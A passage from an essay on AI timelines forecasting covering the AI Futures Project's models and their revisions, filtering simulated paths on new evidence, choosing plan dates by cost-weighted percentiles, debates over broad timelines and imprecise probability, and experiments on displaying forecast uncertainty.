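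In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more ways of estimating how capable AI must be to automate coding. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over unaided work. Automated coding would need an uplift of 20, a gain of 19, so the gain would have to double about 4.25 times. At five months per doubling, that would take about 21 months, until May 2028. For the full forecast, each author weighted the three methods, and the combined distribution drew on each in proportion to its weight.

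All three authors used the same model, with their own inputs and their own adjustments to the result. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for automated coding:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

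The early ends are within five months of each other, while the late ends are 40 years apart.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods agreed, and this made him slightly more confident. But the methods share the same feedback loop, compute projections and guesses from the same people, so their agreement is not the reason for confidence it would be if they were independent.

### When the formula is wrong

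Monte Carlo simulation handles uncertainty about a model's input values well. It handles structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right form, only if someone thinks to include alternative forms.

In about 40% of runs of the AI Futures Project's first timelines model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In mid-2025, a computational physicist who had gone through the code pointed out that the horizon in these runs reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6, and the total never exceeds 45 months however many doublings there are. This limit is the same whatever the horizon is today and whatever horizon coding requires.

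The table shows how much this matters. It starts from the model's horizon of 15 minutes, assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out any effect of AI on research. Lifland and a co-author chose the two required horizons.

| Horizon required | Doublings | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
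| No limit | No limit | Never | 45 months |

On the steady trend, the disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast by more than two years. On the accelerating trend, it shifts the forecast by only eight months, so much of the effect that appears to come from the inputs depends on the choice of curve. Yet the original model used the same values for the 10% and the 15-minute starting point in every run, so its published spread didn't include uncertainty about either.

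The critic fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fit almost equally well, so the data couldn't show which was right, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critic also found that the write-up showed a curve fitted to benchmark scores, while the simulation used dates the forecasters had estimated themselves.

Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted several mistakes, including a widely shared graph that did not match the model, and paid the critic $500. They defended using judgement where data was missing, and called the model the "least bad" one available. They have a point about judgement, since leaving out a factor for lack of data amounts to guessing that it has no effect. But readers needed to know how much of the result was judgement. By then, a revised version of the model had median dates for superhuman coding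 of 2029 and 2030 for the two main forecasters, and a 25% to 40% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027.

One way to test a model's form is to fit different curves to part of the data and see which best predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this for four measures of AI capability. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, and two separate straight lines predicted best across those three. This suggests a step up to a faster pace more than a curve steepening towards infinity, though no test on past data can rule out another change of pace.

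The rebuilt model of December 2025 put the median date for full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the old model did. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the steady one, while the new model gave December 2031. Updated inputs account for about one year of the five-year gap between January 2027 and December 2031. Slower expected growth in compute and staff accounts for about another year, as does counting the compute that experiments need. The remaining two years come from a weaker effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated.

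Part of that last change corrected an unnoticed assumption. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast, even though each further improvement is usually harder to find. No input represented this assumption, so running the model more times could not have revealed it. The new model gave only a 9% chance of superhuman coding before the date that had been the old model's median. Rebuilding the model had changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI had.

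Forecasters can widen a distribution by hand to allow for errors like this. In August 2026, Halstead's version of the model gave automated coding a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures too confident and lowered each by about ten percentage points. Lifland had moved the first model's median from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and was glad of it when the rebuilt model gave an even later date. Lifland kept making the same kind of adjustment, but the next big surprise favored earlier dates.

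### Keeping only the paths that fit

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive from their model and less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at under 4%. They concluded that their model was wrong. The model now underestimated AI's effect on research, and the December 2025 rebuild had moved the dates later partly by weakening that effect.

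They first kept the model as it was and discarded every simulated path that did not match the new estimate. This is a simple form of Bayesian inference, which Squiggle lacks. In the three-line model, suppose that five years pass and AI has still not reached the target. The forecaster deletes the 30% of draws in which AI had already reached it, which raises the median from 6.1 to 7.1 years from the start. In the remaining draws, the typical gap is also larger, at about 4 orders of magnitude instead of 3.5, and growth is a little slower.

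In the AI Futures Model's surviving paths, AI typically already matched the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which would let a company do without its human researchers, was February 2027. Before the update, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because the paths that met this requirement were accelerating less steeply. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

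Filtering can correct the inputs. If the model has the right form and its only fault is that some input values were too low, the surviving paths are the ones with better values, and their later dates are better forecasts. But filtering shrinks the sample, since fewer than 400 of every 10,000 paths would show a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Any error in the 1.7 figure also affects the result, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold.

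The filter cannot add something that no path contains. In the three-line model, growth is constant within every draw, so if compute growth has stopped, the filter will keep the draws with slow growth, which still give an arrival date. The AI Futures Model could likewise match the 1.7 for the wrong reason, by modelling a speed-up from another source as an effect of research taste. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the inputs and the structure to explain what had gone wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

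Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives extra compute for experiments as one possible explanation for much of the acceleration. Tadepalli's other objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. In the model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert AI is another milestone of AI research, so evidence of faster research brings forward the dates of both. People with long timelines usually dispute this step because they expect AI to need data from other fields that AI research alone can't supply. METR's report covers only AI research, so the filtered paths still rely on the model's original, untested assumption about this step.

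## Whether distributions lead to better decisions

A distribution takes more work to produce and read than a single number. That work is worthwhile only if the spread would change what somebody does, which depends on how bad it would be for them if the forecast were too high or too low.

### The cost of being early or late

Suppose a government wants safeguards ready by the time AI reaches the target in the compute-gap example, where the median was 6.1 years. The government pays for upkeep it doesn't yet need if the safeguards are early, and the country is unprotected if they are late. Assume each year late is three times as bad as each year early. If the safeguards are ready at date *d*, the cumulative distribution F(*d*) is the chance that AI has reached the target by then.

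Moving *d* slightly later has two effects. If AI has already arrived, which has probability F(*d*), the country goes unprotected for longer, at a cost of 3 per year. If it hasn't, the government saves upkeep of 1 per year. Expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

3 × F(*d*) = 1 × (1 − F(*d*)), so F(*d*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

The best date is therefore the 25th percentile, which is 4.7 years in the example. Planning for the median raises the expected cost from the equivalent of 2.8 years of upkeep to 3.6. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide how many papers to stock before knowing the demand.

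| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Best percentile | Date in the compute-gap example |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 75th | 8.0 years |
| Equal | 50th | 6.1 years |
| Three times | 25th | 4.7 years |
| Nine times | 10th | 3.7 years |

Each planner here needs only one number from the curve, but which number depends on how much harm they would suffer from being late compared with being early, and the forecaster usually doesn't know that. A forecaster who publishes only a median has in effect assumed that the two are equally bad. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, a planner for whom being late is three times as bad as being early would have aimed for about 2028 instead of the median of 2030.

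The percentile rule also assumes that costs build up steadily. If being unprepared instead causes a single loss equal to ten years of upkeep, the best date to be ready in the example is about 3.3 years away, which leaves a 6% chance of being late. The government should then delay only while the chance of arrival is below 10% a year. To calculate that chance, it needs the height of the probability curve at each date as well as the percentiles.

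A point estimate is enough for a decision when overestimates and underestimates of the same size do equal harm. The best estimate to use is the median if the harm grows in proportion to the error, and the mean if it grows with the square of the error. Even a rough estimate is enough when the same action is best across the whole forecast range. For example, a company that finds a serious security hole in the servers holding its AI models should fix it whether AI that matches top experts arrives in 2028 or 2045.

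### Planning across a wide range

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that almost everyone should have "broad timelines", and that this should change what they work on. His main reason for a wide distribution is expert disagreement. Someone with a narrow range must think that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right instead, although among equals that should happen about half the time. This is a good argument for a wide distribution, but it doesn't determine where the centre should be. Forecasters have recently erred mostly by expecting slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to shift an average of their distributions earlier as well as keeping it wide.

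Ord warns against two ways of misusing a wide range of possible dates. The first is to pick whichever date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't erupt, just because experts also find that outcome credible. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, by which time only hurried responses may be possible.

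Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge against transformative AI arriving early, by preparing for that more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it then. He thinks people who already work on AI risk do this, and may even be betting on early arrival. They could be neglecting plans for a world in which transformative AI comes in 2035, when the leading companies and the balance of power between the US and China may be different, and public feeling about AI may be much stronger.

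If transformative AI arrives late, there is also time for projects that grow slowly. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, has grown to more than 10,000 members since Ord co-founded it in 2009. His clearest example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to having an effect. Ord's forecast gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless in that case and keep its full value otherwise, its expected value falls by 20%. Ord adds that it isn't unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best, and then a 20% cut wouldn't change the choice.

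The calculation uses the chance of arrival within five years, which can't be worked out from Ord's median of 2038 alone. The result also depends heavily on whose curve the writer accepts. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, which is for a somewhat different milestone, a book begun then would have kept a little under half its value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

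### Accepting the curve and still working on short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that people can accept a wide distribution and still do best to focus on short timelines. One reason is that he thinks a given effort makes more difference if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the risks are greater in that case, and it is easier to plan for a world that looks like today's. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, more useful than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI comes soon.

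Suppose a researcher can choose between a project that helps only if AI arrives within five years and one that helps only if it arrives later. On Ord's curve, the later arrival is four times as likely, so the short-timeline project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good when AI arrives early as the other would when AI arrives late. If the short-timeline project would also do half as much good as the other when AI arrives late, it needs to do only more than twice as much good when AI arrives early. Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at about 50%, and with those odds the short-timeline project is the better choice if it would do any more good in its scenario than the other would in its own.

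Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes the first part of the argument. It accepts that neglect and the risk of an AI takeover are important reasons to focus on early arrival, but finds major considerations on the other side, including one about the expected value of the future. The note keeps the probability of each scenario separate from the leverage of work aimed at it. This is useful because two people with the same distribution can disagree about what to do, and a better distribution won't settle their disagreement.

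### Is the curve more precise than the evidence?

A wide distribution expresses a lot of uncertainty about the date, but it still gives an exact probability for every year. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected to this in a forum discussion of *AI 2027*. If a modeller choosing the median for some input can find no good reason to prefer 40 to 50, DiGiovanni would keep the whole range from 40 to 50 instead of picking one number. He would still reject some medians, such as 2060 for AGI, which he considers unreasonably late.

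The formal version of this idea is imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions and updates each of them on new evidence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*). For AI timelines, this would mean a set of curves. The chance of arrival by 2030 might be 10% on the lowest curve and 40% on the highest, and the forecaster would not choose a single figure between them. An 80% interval, by contrast, is a range of dates taken from one curve. In DiGiovanni's view, averaging 10% and 40% to get 25% would discard the information that the reasons for neither end clearly outweigh the reasons for the other.

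A forecast given as a range of probabilities can be hard to act on. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, offered in succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability of rain will take at least one, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But someone whose probability is "between 10% and 80%" could reasonably regard each bet as optional, turn both down and miss the guaranteed $5.

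They could avoid this by betting as if the probability were 45%, the middle of the range, but Elga objects that they would then be relying on an exact probability again. The philosopher Chandler replies that Elga's principle is stronger than he has justified, and that at least one version of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker one. So it is still unsettled whether perfectly rational people need exact probabilities.

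Suppose the government in the earlier example can't decide between the compute-gap curve and one on which everything takes 50% longer. With three-to-one costs, the best date is 4.7 years on the first curve and 7.0 years on the second. Any date outside that range is worse on both curves than the nearer end of the range. Within it, a later date improves the result on the second curve but worsens it on the first. The two curves therefore narrow the choice, but to pick a date the government still has to weight them, at least implicitly. Equal weights give 5.5 years.

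Greenblatt thinks people usually do better by acting on their best estimates, with extra caution where the downside is large. He argues that ranges covering every plausible belief would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and would rule out almost every action. DiGiovanni answers that ranges can be narrower where the evidence is stronger, and that a best guess made under pressure need not be what someone believes. Both points are compatible with using a weighted curve to make a decision. A forecaster can publish that curve and also say how much the answer changes when the weights change.

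Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI to supply a base rate, and that no theory is good enough to calculate the probability. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that expert guesses are a poor one.

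They also say that a good track record can't justify these numbers. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under a logarithmic score, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score higher. That figure assumes the two forecast different events, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference between them does. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone will answer about AI.

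This is a strong objection to relying on very small probabilities, but a weaker one to using the middle of a timelines curve. A few dozen independent forecasts are enough to show whether events that someone puts at 25% happen about half the time. Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasting AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record. They worry about how those milestones are defined, because one that is easy to check, such as an exam score, may reveal little about AI's effects on the world. The milestones that matter most to planners, such as AI capable of taking over, are harder to define and will be reached at most once.

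Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, instead of relying on extinction probabilities. Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can show that the risk is high, nobody can show that it is low either, so a policy should also have to work if the risk is high. The exact probability hardly matters when one policy works in both cases. But if no policy does, as may happen with a decision to restrict AI development, someone still has to judge how likely each case is.

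### Telling people about the spread

Most people who ask when powerful AI is coming don't want a probability distribution. One reader of Ord's essay told friends that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and most of them found this vague and unhelpful. A single year is easier to remember, but it can discredit the person who gives it. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the date after which they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will take it as a median. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

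Probabilities can mislead people too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. For Narayanan and Kapoor, an optimistic estimate would be about a thousand times smaller. Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because people disagree about what "likely" means.

Ord and his readers discussed several compromises. The shortest is to say that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another gives just the 25th and 75th percentiles. A third adds the median, much as US universities do when reporting admitted students' test scores, and a five-number version also includes the 5th and 95th percentiles. The reader with the puzzled friends thought even three numbers would confuse more than 90% of them.

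The three-number version is especially useful for planners because it matches the cost rule. The 25th percentile suits someone for whom being late is three times as bad as being early, the median suits someone for whom they are equally bad, and the 75th percentile suits someone for whom being early is three times as bad as being late. The 5th and 95th percentiles suit people for whom being late or being early, respectively, is nineteen times as bad. The two-date sentence is better for conversation, as long as the speaker makes clear that the first date is a real possibility but not the expected date.

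### What happens when people use the spread

Experiments on everyday forecasts suggest that non-experts can use a distribution to make better choices. Susan Joslyn and colleagues tested this with weather forecasts, paying participants according to how their decisions turned out. In one study, participants acted as city administrators facing possible bad weather, and those who saw the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions than those who didn't. If the payments hadn't reflected the cost of precautions, participants could have taken precautions every time without losing anything.

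Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, applied the same method to catching a bus. Participants in a large online experiment saw predicted arrival times in a phone app and decided when to catch the bus. A computer then drew the actual arrival time at random, and participants earned more if, for example, they waited less at the stop. Some saw only a point estimate, while others also saw the uncertainty as text, an interval, a density curve, a cumulative curve or a "quantile dotplot". One version of the dotplot had 50 dots, each representing a 2% chance, so people could count dots instead of judging areas.

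With the 50-dot display, people's choices had an expected payoff of 97% of the best possible, compared with about 92% with the point estimate, a difference of five percentage points (95% confidence interval: two to eight points). The dots therefore closed more than half of the remaining gap. Each person's choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of three points, four points lower than with the point estimate. Cumulative curves did nearly as well as the dots and better than the supposedly simpler intervals and density curves, although earlier researchers had thought cumulative curves hard for the public to read. The results for text depended on which probability it reported, as expected from the cost rule.

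These results apply only partly to decisions about AI. Fernandes and colleagues knew the distribution of arrival times because they had built it from bus data and drew the outcomes from it themselves. Nobody knows whether an AI timelines curve is right, and a planner who carefully follows a badly wrong one could do worse than someone who ignores it. Participants also made many decisions about catching buses and saw the outcome each time. With the best displays, their payoffs rose by about five points during the experiment, as much as the 50-dot display's advantage over the point estimate. A government preparing for transformative AI can't practice this way because the arrival happens only once, and its officials may not agree on how harmful a year of delay would be.

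Decisions made often, such as how much computing power a company should rent each quarter, are closer to the bus experiment because the people making them can compare forecasts with results and adjust. The findings about format are also easier to apply to AI, since they concern how people read a distribution rather than where it came from. Kokotajlo and Ord both drew their forecasts as density curves, which did worse in the bus experiment than cumulative curves or dots. A reader deciding whether to start a five-year book could look at a 50-dot version of Ord's forecast and count about ten dots before the book would take effect and forty after.
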